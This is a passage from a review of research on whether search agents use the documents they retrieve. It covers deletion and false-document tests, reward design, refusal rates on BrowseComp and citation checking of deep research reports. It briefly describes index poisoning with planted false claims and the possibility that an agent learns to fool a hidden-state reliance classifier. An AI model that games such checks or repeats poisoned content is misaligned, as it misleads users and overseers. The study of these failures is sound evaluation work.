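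In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) edited the passage that states the answer and then repeated the entire search. On their two sets of multi-hop questions, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 gave the original answer 24.1% and 28.5% of the time before the edit. Afterwards it gave the new answer 15.0% and 19.3% of the time, about two thirds as often. The agent may have relied on memory in the remaining cases, but it may also have failed to find the edited passage or found the old answer elsewhere.

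### Following a false document

Replacement tests give an agent a higher score when it repeats a false claim from an altered document. Repeating the claim shows that the document influenced the answer, but an agent with a perfect score would repeat whatever its retrieved documents said, true or false.

Yang and colleagues added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia index of 21 million passages and left the passage with the right answer in place. One copy changed 46.0% of Search-R1's previously correct answers to the false one, and eight copies changed 69.1%. Across seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning, eight copies changed between 58.6% and 72.9% of each agent's previously correct answers.

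Search-R1 depended just as heavily on copies of a true claim. With eight copies of either a true or a false claim in the index, it made about 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.5, because it stopped once a passage stated an answer. In three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, eight false copies changed 25–34% of answers when the agent had retrieved the original evidence and 70–85% when it hadn't, so much of the failure comes from ending the search too early. When the researchers removed the evidence from the index, Search-R1 almost never declined to answer.

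An agent that relies on its memory can do better when the retrieved documents are false. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a new document for each query, and could make every document false. They tested 12 systems, including Search-R1 and AutoRefine, and found that the systems still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly from memory when every document was false.

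Their reliability score gives those answers full credit, whereas D-Inv would count the same behavior as a failure to use the documents. Which scoring is preferable depends on whether the documents or the model's memory is more likely to be right, and a test with planted errors can't show which is more likely in ordinary searches. Ideally, an agent would compare the sources, notice the conflict and search again, but none of the three classes in the replacement test identifies agents that do this.

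### Predicting reliance from hidden states

Search-G1 makes the deletion test part of the reward. Running the test on every attempt would take a lot of computation, because the model would have to generate another answer for each attempt that includes a search. That could add 16,000 generations for every 25 training updates. Cheng and colleagues instead train a small classifier to predict the test's result from the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers the model computes for each token.

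1. They save a copy of the model and have it attempt 300 questions set aside for this purpose.
2. They delete the documents from each valid attempt with a search and record whether the answer changes.
3. They train the classifier to predict that result from the hidden state at the end of the original answer. Its output, *d*, runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely deletion is to change the answer.
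4. A second classifier reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any search. Its output, *b*, estimates whether the model could answer without retrieval.
5. During training, the two classifiers score new attempts without deleting anything.

The reward uses both numbers:

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid output | −0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 |
| Correct after a search | 1 + 0.6 × *d* × (1 − *b*), minus 0.02 for searching more than once |
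| Correct without a search | 1 + 0.5 × *b* |

When *b* is 0.1, the model probably can't answer from memory. A correct attempt with one search then earns 1.49 if *d* is 0.9, but only 1.05 if *d* is 0.1. When *b* is 0.9, the same attempts with one search earn 1.05 and 1.01, while a correct direct answer earns 1.45. The agent therefore gains most by reading the documents when it needs them and answering directly otherwise.

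GRPO partly undoes this design. When all the attempts in a group are correct and all used one search, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor (1 − *b*) almost completely. Training then favors the attempts with the highest *d* about as strongly on a question the model could have answered from memory as on one it couldn't. The factor matters only when the group is mixed, for example when some attempts answered without searching.

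The classifier predicts deletion results well at first. Its AUC is the probability that it scores a random attempt whose answer changes higher than a random attempt whose answer doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. At 3 billion parameters, it reaches 0.959 on NQ and 0.871 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Simple features such as the number of searches, the length of the response or the word overlap between answer and evidence reach at most about 0.60, so the classifier uses more than these.

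The classifier becomes less accurate as the model learns. After 150 updates of a 3-billion-parameter model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a classifier left unchanged has an AUC of 0.589, only a little better than chance, while one refitted during training has an AUC of 0.878. Training changes the model's hidden states, the kinds of attempts it makes and which questions it can answer from memory, so the relationship the classifier learned no longer holds. The agent may also learn to produce states that score well without relying more on the documents, though one can't tell from the falling AUC whether this happened. Cheng and colleagues refit both classifiers about every 25 updates, which takes at most 1,800 extra generations.

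### What happens when parts of the reward are removed

The ablations, in which Cheng and colleagues removed or altered one part of the method at a time, show which parts matter. These are the results for 3 billion parameters on 2WikiMultiHopQA, averaged over four training runs:

| Version | Exact match | TC | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Search-G1 | 0.368 | 0.972 | 2.81 |
| Classifiers never refitted | 0.357 | 0.906 | 3.23 |
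| No reliance reward | 0.354 | 0.797 | 1.99 |
| No cost for repeated searches | 0.338 | 0.920 | 3.58 |
| Reliance reward ignores *b* | 0.347 | 0.877 | 3.12 |
| *b* shuffled between questions in the reliance reward | 0.341 | 0.869 | 3.20 |
| No bonus for direct answers | 0.352 | 0.915 | 2.95 |

Removing the reliance reward lowers TC by far the most, from 0.972 to 0.797, but reduces accuracy only slightly. The way TC treats direct answers is unlikely to explain this drop. The agent searches less without that reward, and if it therefore answers directly more often, TC should rise.

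The score of 0.797 is also lower than Search-R1's 0.913 and the untrained model's 0.877. The other reward terms encourage direct answers and discourage repeated searches, and on their own they seem to make the agent rely on documents less. Some of the reliance reward's effect therefore comes from counteracting those terms.

Shuffling *b* between questions does about as much harm as ignoring it, so the estimate is useful only when it belongs to the right question. In a sample of 180 answers, the advantage an attempt received correlated at 0.41 with human ratings of support, compared with 0.02 when the researchers shuffled the reliance scores among comparable attempts.

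Other results are harder to explain. Refitting the classifiers every 10 updates instead of every 25 gives a TC of 0.895 and an exact match of 0.333, both worse than never refitting them. Raising the weight on reliance from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers TC to 0.911, and raising the penalty for repeated searches from 0.02 to 0.05 makes the agent search more often, at 3.57 searches per question. The method evidently works well at the chosen settings, but its gains depend on those settings more than the stale-classifier explanation would suggest. Proof-of-Use, another training method, needs no such classifier because it alters the evidence when computing the reward.

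## BrowseComp agents when the supporting documents are missing

The deletion tests on Search-R1 and similar agents removed documents after the search had ended. The May 2026 study *LiveBrowseComp* instead removed the supporting documents before the search began, and it tested much larger models on much harder questions. It concluded that these agents often use search mainly to confirm what they already know.

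### BrowseComp and its fixed document collection

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. The answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. For example, one question with the answer "Mountain Bluebird" describes a US state through clues such as its population growth, the year its governor married and its border with a region of a neighboring country. An agent must identify the state as Idaho before it can name the bird.

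BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, and agents normally search the live web for the rest. Nobody can remove the evidence from the live web, or list in advance which pages contain it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a fixed collection:

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer, and had it find web pages that support each clue.
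2. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages. They marked the text that justifies each clue and searched for further pages where something was missing.
3. The researchers added distracting pages, which they collected by running Google searches for parts of each question.

The final dataset has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support at least one clue, and 2.9 of these are also "gold", meaning they contain the final answer. A gold document can contain the answer implicitly. For example, if the question asks how many papers someone has published, a web page listing seven papers is gold even if the number 7 never appears on it.

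Later studies sometimes describe gold documents as sufficient for deriving the answer, but a document can be labeled gold without being sufficient. In the Corvell Observatory example, the passage stating that Marrow was born in Ghent would be gold, while the passage naming her as the architect would only be evidence. An agent that retrieved only the gold passage would have no reason to think Marrow was relevant.

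Search-R1 does poorly on this benchmark. With the best retriever Chen and colleagues tried, the 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 answered 10.4% of the questions correctly and made about 1.7 searches per question, while GPT-5 answered 70.1% correctly and made about 22.

Most of the agents tested on BrowseComp since then are general-purpose models such as GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. The studies that test them don't describe how they were trained to search, so a failure to use evidence can't be attributed to outcome rewards. More is known about a few specialized agents. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tongyi DeepResearch's training included GRPO, that WebSailor's used another reinforcement learning method, and that MiroThinker was trained to sustain hundreds of tool calls.

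### Accuracy without search

*LiveBrowseComp* first measured closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with search switched off. A question counted as solved if any of the model's four attempts was correct (pass@4). On BrowseComp, the six models tested scored between 20.4% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 44.5% (MiniMax M2.5).

With a pass@4 of 44.5%, MiniMax's average accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it solved each of those questions only once in four attempts, to 44.5%, if it solved them every time. The prompt also told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, so for some of the solved questions the model named a plausible candidate and happened to be right, although guessing correctly on questions this obscure still requires a lot of relevant knowledge.

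### Searching an index without the evidence

The researchers then removed all the evidence and gold documents from the BrowseComp-Plus index and let the agents search what was left. Every model did worse than it had without any search:

| Model | Closed-book, pass@4 | Search with evidence removed, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
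| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

According to *LiveBrowseComp*, a robust agent would discount the useless results and keep its plausible answer from memory. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that agents depend on memory and use search to confirm what they remember, so they fail when search doesn't confirm it.

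That reading treats answering from memory as the right response to a failed search. But if the index contains no evidence, every correct answer in this test is unsupported. An agent that searches, finds nothing and declines to answer is behaving as a grounded agent should, yet it scores zero on that question. The average of 6.2% could therefore come from agents that mostly declined or from agents that mostly followed distracting pages to a wrong answer. An agent that answers 6 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest is far more trustworthy than one that answers 6 correctly and 94 wrongly, but both score 6%.

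*LiveBrowseComp* counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Its judge model extracts a final answer from each response, or writes "None" if there isn't one, and then marks the response correct or incorrect. "None" never matches the reference answer.

The instructions also differed between the two conditions. Models without search had to commit to a best guess, while four of the six models with search got a default prompt to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that ran out of steps or space got a further prompt for a final answer, but still one based on the information it had gathered. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the different instructions.

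Scoring by pass@4 probably widens the gap, because a model that guesses a different candidate on each attempt has four chances to be right, while an agent that finds no support for any of the four candidates and declines every time has none. The experiment needed separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, and ideally a run in which the searching agents were also told to guess.

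It's also uncertain whether all the evidence was removed. Chen and colleagues don't report having people check the distracting pages, so some may support the answer. Yang and colleagues were more careful when they deleted evidence from their Wikipedia index. They queried the retriever with the question, the answer and the deleted passage, and repeated this until no remaining passage stated the answer. But leftover evidence would have raised the scores in the table, so it can't explain why they are low.

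### How often models decline

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, counted refusals separately. They gave four general-purpose models BrowseComp-Plus questions with passages but no search tool. Some passages contained the answer, and others were on topic but didn't.

| Model | Declined when the passages lacked the answer | Declined when the passages contained it |
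|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.6% | 0.0% |

In most of these runs, the conversation also included the model's earlier wrong answer, which affected how often it declined. Without it, Gemma declined on about 71% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. Nemotron almost never declined, however little the passages contained. The 6.2% average could easily hide differences this large between models.

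The comparison is imperfect because Pagadala and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, whereas the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% comes from questions that a model had answered correctly at least once. A model might be more likely to keep an answer when its confidence is high, although its confidence isn't always higher for correct memories than for false ones.

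Outcome rewards discourage declining, because an exact-match reward gives a refusal 0, the same as a wrong answer, while any guess that might be right has a higher expected reward. Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with Search-R1's method and used a prompt that allowed it to decline. Before training, the model declined 47% of the questions whose evidence they had deleted. After 100 training steps, it declined between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. If the large agents learned to search in a similar way, most of their failures with the evidence removed would be wrong answers, not refusals.

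The missing evidence only partly explains even the untrained model's 47% refusal rate. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested declined to answer just 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Some refusals with the evidence present may have been justified, because the agent hadn't found it.

Changing the reward can restore some willingness to decline. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate amount for declining:

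reward for declining = 1 − p^γ − adjustment

Here p is the share of attempts on which an earlier version of the model answered that question correctly, with a minimum of 0.05. A smaller exponent γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, makes the model more willing to answer. With γ at 0.2 and no adjustment, the reward for declining is 0.45 on a question the model almost never gets right and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. The adjustment lowers this reward when the model declines more often than expected and raises it when the model declines too rarely. Without such safeguards, the method can fail badly. The model declined 99.9% of questions when the researchers skipped the usual preliminary training and gave a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining.

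Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three multi-hop question sets. With the new reward, the share of correct answers fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, while refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. Wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9%. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were correct, rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

That trade-off is worthwhile for most purposes, but it isn't evidence that answers are better supported. The reward for declining depends on how often the model gets the question right, not on what it retrieved, so it still favors giving a reliably remembered answer after a search that found nothing.

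### Where the queries come from

The third test in *LiveBrowseComp* examined trajectories on BrowseComp-Plus with the evidence left in place. It classified a query as model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it first appeared in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

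This shows that agents base their searches on their own hypotheses, but this can be sensible. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kimi K2.6 answered the question about the state bird. It proposed one state or capital after another, including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix, and checked each against the clues until it reached Idaho. Many of those queries would count as model-originated, yet the documents could fully support the final answer.

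GLM 5.1 also started from its own guess on the same question. It misread the clue about the border, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered "Himalayan Monal". Kimi, by contrast, dropped the guesses that failed. Counting where queries come from can't show this difference.

Sang and colleagues more usefully distinguish memory that only prompts a query from memory that supports the answer. They turn each trajectory into a graph in which every query is a node. If a query's results visibly contributed to another query or to the answer, a link runs from the first to the second. Content that appears in neither the question nor earlier results is linked to a separate node for prior knowledge. A language model draws most of the links. On 100 trajectories that people also mapped by hand, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and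 spurious links.

The researchers used these graphs to predict which answers were correct, based on how the evidence was organized, whether the question's clues were linked to the answer, and how much the answer relied on prior knowledge. On questions whose clues can be checked independently, the AUC was 0.840 on one benchmark and 0.856 on another. The AUC fell to 0.777 and 0.769 when they counted prior knowledge anywhere in the trajectory, not just in the parts leading to the answer. This suggests that an unsupported guess early in the search matters less than one the answer depends on.

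The graphs also helped identify correct answers that relied on unverified memory. Sang and colleagues audited 100 trajectories in which the graph score and the correctness of the answer disagreed, and 32 of them had a correct answer but a poor score. Many of those agents had searched too much, and a smaller group had relied on unverified memory. Because the audit covers only disagreements, it doesn't show how often agents rely on memory overall.

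### What counts as using the evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often agents used the evidence they found. When a search returned a document that supports the answer, the evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

The agents may use more than a third of the evidence they need, because an agent can act on a document without mentioning it, or return to it after more than three rounds. Retrieving the same document repeatedly can also lower the measured rate. If a gold document appears in rounds 5, 12 and 19, and the agent writes about it only after round 5, counting each appearance separately gives a rate of one third, even though the agent used the document the first time it saw it. Such repetition is common.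 Liu, Mao and colleagues found that after an agent first retrieved a gold document, between 58% and 74% of its later searches added no new evidence.

The results for GLM 5.1 also suggest that the low rate is partly due to the definition. In a different setup on the same benchmark, GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, which would be unlikely if it ignored three quarters of the evidence that mattered. The opposite error is also possible, since an agent can repeat a retrieved fact that had no influence on its answer.

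### Questions about recent facts

A benchmark can't easily measure how well a model searches if the model already knows many of the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore uses 335 new questions that depend on facts published in the previous 90 days. The questions draw on databases of news, films, games, sports results, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and leave out widely reported events. One question asks for the title of an obscure 2026 film, and its clues include a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. Reviewers removed any question whose recent clues they could replace with older sources, and any that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

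Without search, every model scored below 2% on these questions. With search, the 11 models tested averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. Nine models dropped by 25 to 40 percentage points, the range given in the study's abstract. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2, dropped by 23.1 and 13.8 points. Seed 2.0 had the largest drop, at 35.8 points.

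The new questions don't seem to be harder for people than BrowseComp's. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp. The agents solved many BrowseComp questions in only a few turns, as one would expect if they were confirming an answer they already suspected, but these quick successes mostly disappeared on the new questions.

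It is therefore plausible that scores dropped because the agents could no longer rely on memory, but the individual scores support this explanation only weakly. MiniMax M2.5 had solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without search, compared with 25.5% for Kimi-K2.6, so it should have lost much more. But the two lost similar amounts, 32.4 points for MiniMax and 30.7 for Kimi-K2.6. Another possible explanation is that the search service all the agents used covers obscure recent pages less well than older ones.

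The closed-book result is more informative about support. Memory alone solves fewer than 2% of the questions, so nearly all the correct answers must have depended on searching. A correct answer on BrowseComp or NQ doesn't show that the agent relied on searching. Even when an answer did depend on searching, the documents may not establish it, because an agent could find a likely candidate and guess without checking every clue.

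### Wrong answers after retrieving the right document

Agents can also fail when the evidence is available. Liu, Mao and colleagues ran six agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the same retriever and tools. They recorded a run as incomplete if the agent gave no final answer. Subtracting correct answers and incomplete runs from the total leaves the answers that were judged wrong, which may include some explicit refusals:

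| Agent | Correct | No final answer | Answered but judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 12.8% | 49.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 38.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 55.2% | 1.3% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 16.5% | 14.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 9.8% | 16.1% |

The table shows that with all the evidence in place, Tongyi DeepResearch and Qwen3.5 had similar accuracy, but Qwen3.5 gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Most of Tongyi's failures were runs that filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, before it reached an answer. These failures aren't deliberate refusals, but they don't mislead users the way wrong answers do.

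Liu, Mao and colleagues then divided the failures by whether the agent had retrieved at least one gold document. Five of the agents had done so in 36% to 48% of their failures. Kimi K2.6 had done so in 52%, or about 76% when incomplete runs are excluded, so it had usually retrieved a document containing the right answer when it gave a wrong one.

However, the agent may not have seen the answer in that document. The search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each result, and the agents typically opened the full text of only one to three documents per question. Chen and colleagues found that for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens. A gold document also may not show that its answer fits all the clues. Liu, Mao and colleagues therefore report a stricter category, in which the agent had retrieved every gold document for the question. This category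 covers 71% of Kimi's failures after retrieving a gold document and 57% of gpt-oss-120b's.

Some of the answers judged wrong may also be right. About a fifth of Kimi's wrong-marked answers were so close to the reference text that they may have differed only in formatting or extra explanation. Even with all the evidence, a model can still answer incorrectly. When Liu, Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4o every evidence document and no search tool, it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. In a similar test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents were enough to answer the rest.

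Agents still do far better when they retrieve a gold document. On the 366 questions for which some agents retrieved one and others didn't, those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Liu, Mao and colleagues take the 2.2% as a sign that agents hardly ever succeed from memory alone. This seems to conflict with the closed-book scores of 20% or more for some of the same models, even allowing for four attempts instead of one. The explanation may be that agents that remember an answer can search for it by name, which makes them likely to retrieve the gold document. Their success then counts as a success with evidence, although they already knew the answer. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison can't separate skill at searching from searches guided by prior knowledge.

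### Putting the right page first

Pagadala and colleagues tested what happens when an agent doesn't have to find the page. They ran Qwen3.5 on 25 questions and Nemotron on 26, all of which the model had earlier answered wrongly from memory, and in half of the runs they reminded the agent of its wrong answer. Three of the conditions they compared matter most here. In one, the agent searched without help. In another, a gold page came first in its first list of results, with a title and a 500-character preview, and the agent had to decide whether to open it. In the third, the agent's instructions included the passages needed for the answer.

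Even when the page was listed first, the agents opened a page with the decisive text in only 36% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and on whether they had been reminded of the wrong answer. Listing the page first raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 6 to 38) and by 10 points for Nemotron (interval −4 to 25). Supplying the passages directly raised it by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, compared with searching unaided. Under Liu, Mao and colleagues' definition, an agent that leaves the page unopened has retrieved a gold document and failed to use it. Fixing that failure requires getting the agent to open the page rather than improving how it reasons about the text.

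The wrong answer from memory mattered less when the passages contained the right one. In the tests without search, stating the wrong answer confidently beforehand then lowered accuracy by at most two points for Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss, but by 16 points for Nemotron.

In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passages already in its instructions, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing, even when asked for a final answer without tools. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could read, 21 were correct.

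## Checking the citations in deep research reports

A BrowseComp answer is usually a single name or phrase. Deep research systems write long reports with links after many of the sentences, and one sentence can be well supported while the next is invented. Evaluators therefore score these reports claim by claim:

1. Split the report into claims.
2. Work out which citations, if any, belong to each claim.
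3. Open the cited pages.
4. Judge whether they support the claim.

How an evaluator splits the text into claims affects the score. Suppose a sentence states that the Corvell Observatory opened in 1931, has three telescopes and belongs to a university, and the cited page confirms only the first two facts. An evaluator who treats the sentence as one claim fails it, while one who splits it into three claims passes two of them. Matching citations to claims is also uncertain, because a single link at the end of a paragraph may cover everything before it or only the last sentence.

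### Citation precision and recall

Two scores are standard. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them roughly as follows:

citation precision = citations that fully or partly support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

Suppose a report on the observatory makes ten claims and has eleven citations:

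| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | One each | The full claim |
| 6 | Two | Half of the claim on each page |
| 7 | Two | The full claim on one page, nothing relevant on the other |
| 8 | One | Part of the claim |
| 9 | One | The right topic, but not the claim |
| 10 | None | |

Nine of the eleven citations support at least part of their claim, so precision is 82%. Claims 1 to 7 have full support, so recall is 70%. A stricter evaluator might pass a citation only if the cited page alone supports the whole claim. Both citations for claim 6 would then fail, and claim 10 would not affect the score because it has no citation. Six of the eleven citations would pass, or 55%.

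An agent can easily raise its precision by citing less. If the agent had cited only claim 1, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. Studies also define these terms differently. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses precision and recall to measure the overlap between the papers an agent cites and a reference list, without checking any claims.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

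Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 language models a web search tool and instructions to write cited reports. The questions came from BrowseComp and DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. A program split each report into sentences and paired them with their citations. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Each pair then got three separate scores of 1 or 0:

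- Link: the page opens and returns content.
- Relevance: a judge model finds that the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- Support: a judge model finds that the page backs the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The pair fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't contain them or leaves the matter uncertain.

| Model | Link | Relevance | Support | Relevance minus support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
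| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 29.7 |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 37.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 36.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 |
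| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 26.3 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 44.3 |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unweighted averages are 97.8% for links, 88.9% for relevance and 54.9% for support. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it.

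Onweller and colleagues call the last score factual accuracy, but a sentence can fail it and still be true. Several features of the method may also make the score too low. The method judges each page separately, so a sentence that combines two sources can fail twice, like claim 6. It also applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which will sometimes pair a page with a sentence it was not meant to support. The relevance judge received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the support judge, it would have missed any evidence further down.

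The study lists 130 questions, but each model probably answered only about 30. Every model's success rate at producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and 130 questions can't produce those values. Pixtral Large succeeded 16.7% of the time, so its scores may come from only five reports.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. With a limit of 2 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 78.6% on support. Its score fell to 45.9% with 10 calls, stayed between 35% and 43% from 30 to 100, and dropped to 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more gradually, from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

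The average drop, given as about 42% in the abstract, is 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. The starting scores may also be based on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 gives 78.6% and 4 out of 5 gives 80%. The researchers don't report the counts.

Their explanation is information overload, where the model mixes up facts because it has too many sources. That is plausible, but an agent with more sources may also write more sentences that combine them, which the scoring penalizes. The agent may also see too little of each source. Chaganti tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote cited summaries of research papers. When the model saw the first 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of the first 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58, without a change in the number of sources.

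### Tracing an error through several agents

Many deep research systems divide the work between agents, each of which rewrites the previous agent's output. A fact or its citation can be lost at any handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to find where these losses occur. They studied the open-source systems AI-Q (from Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searcher agents condense the retrieved pages, researcher agents write notes from the condensed text, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent that drafts the report.

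Their basic test takes one sentence an agent wrote and compares it with the material that agent had received. GPT-5 mini makes the judgments, in this order:

1. If the material doesn't fully support the sentence, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. If it supports the sentence only with the help of passages that had no citation, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. If the sentence has no citation, the agent dropped it.
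4. If the sentence has citations but they don't cover the passages it needs, its citations are insufficient.

Only the first of these errors means that the text is unfaithful. In the others, the agent reported its material correctly, but the citations are missing or incomplete. For example, AI-Q wrote that in 1992 Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of price. A researcher's note had linked this to the company's shareholder letter, but the orchestrator left out the link, so readers can't tell that the statement is well supported.

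Hirsch and colleagues trace an error in the final report by starting with a sentence that its citations don't support. They run the test on the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent passes, they test the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continue until an agent fails or they reach an original document.

One of AI-Q's reports said the US Space Force planned to feed tracking data into shared databases, and linked the claim to three real articles. The orchestrator had accurately repeated the claim from a researcher's note. The researcher had taken it from a summary generated by Tavily, the search service, but none of the pages behind that summary mention the plan.

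The results cover 20 questions:

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors traced to other agents | Errors that are hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 15.2%, nearly all researchers | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4%, all the reporter | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | None | 95% |

Low recall can come from faulty citations as well as from hallucinated claims. MS-Agent's recall is half of AI-Q's, partly because its reports sometimes cite the internal ID of a note, which means nothing to a reader. Multiplying the share of claims without full support by the share of errors that are hallucinations puts the rate of unfaithful claims at about 13% for AI-Q, 8% for MS-Agent and 88% for TrajectoryKit. These figures are rough because they assume one traced error per failed claim, but they rank MS-Agent ahead of AI-Q,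 the reverse of their order by recall.

The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator. It works backward and stops at the first agent that fails, so if a researcher invents a number and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the error is attributed to the orchestrator and counted as a citation problem. But when each agent was tested separately, AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for its orchestrator. Agents that condensed a single document were the most reliable, with error rates between 0.9% and 14.9%. Summaries of several documents had an error rate of 62.0%.

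Hirsch and colleagues used these findings to change AI-Q in two ways, without retraining any model. On 50 questions, the original system had a citation precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. Most of its citations gave some support, but more than a third of its claims lacked full support. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised precision to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%. Giving it raw excerpts instead of the researchers' notes raised them to 94.1% and 69.7%. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the gains of about five points could be due to chance. They don't report a question-by-question comparison, which might settle this.

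A claim can also match the page it cites without being supported by the material the agent received. For example, the test labeled one sentence from AI-Q's orchestrator a hallucination. The sentence described a Japanese study of how much consumers would pay for safer food. Some of its details were missing from the material the orchestrator had received but appear on the cited page, which suggests that they came from the model's training. This resembles the post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described.

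### Checking claims against everything the agent retrieved

A check that covers only the cited pages will mark a claim as unsupported if its evidence is on a page that the agent read but didn't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek were largely grounded in search results, but that some claims relied on results the response never cited.

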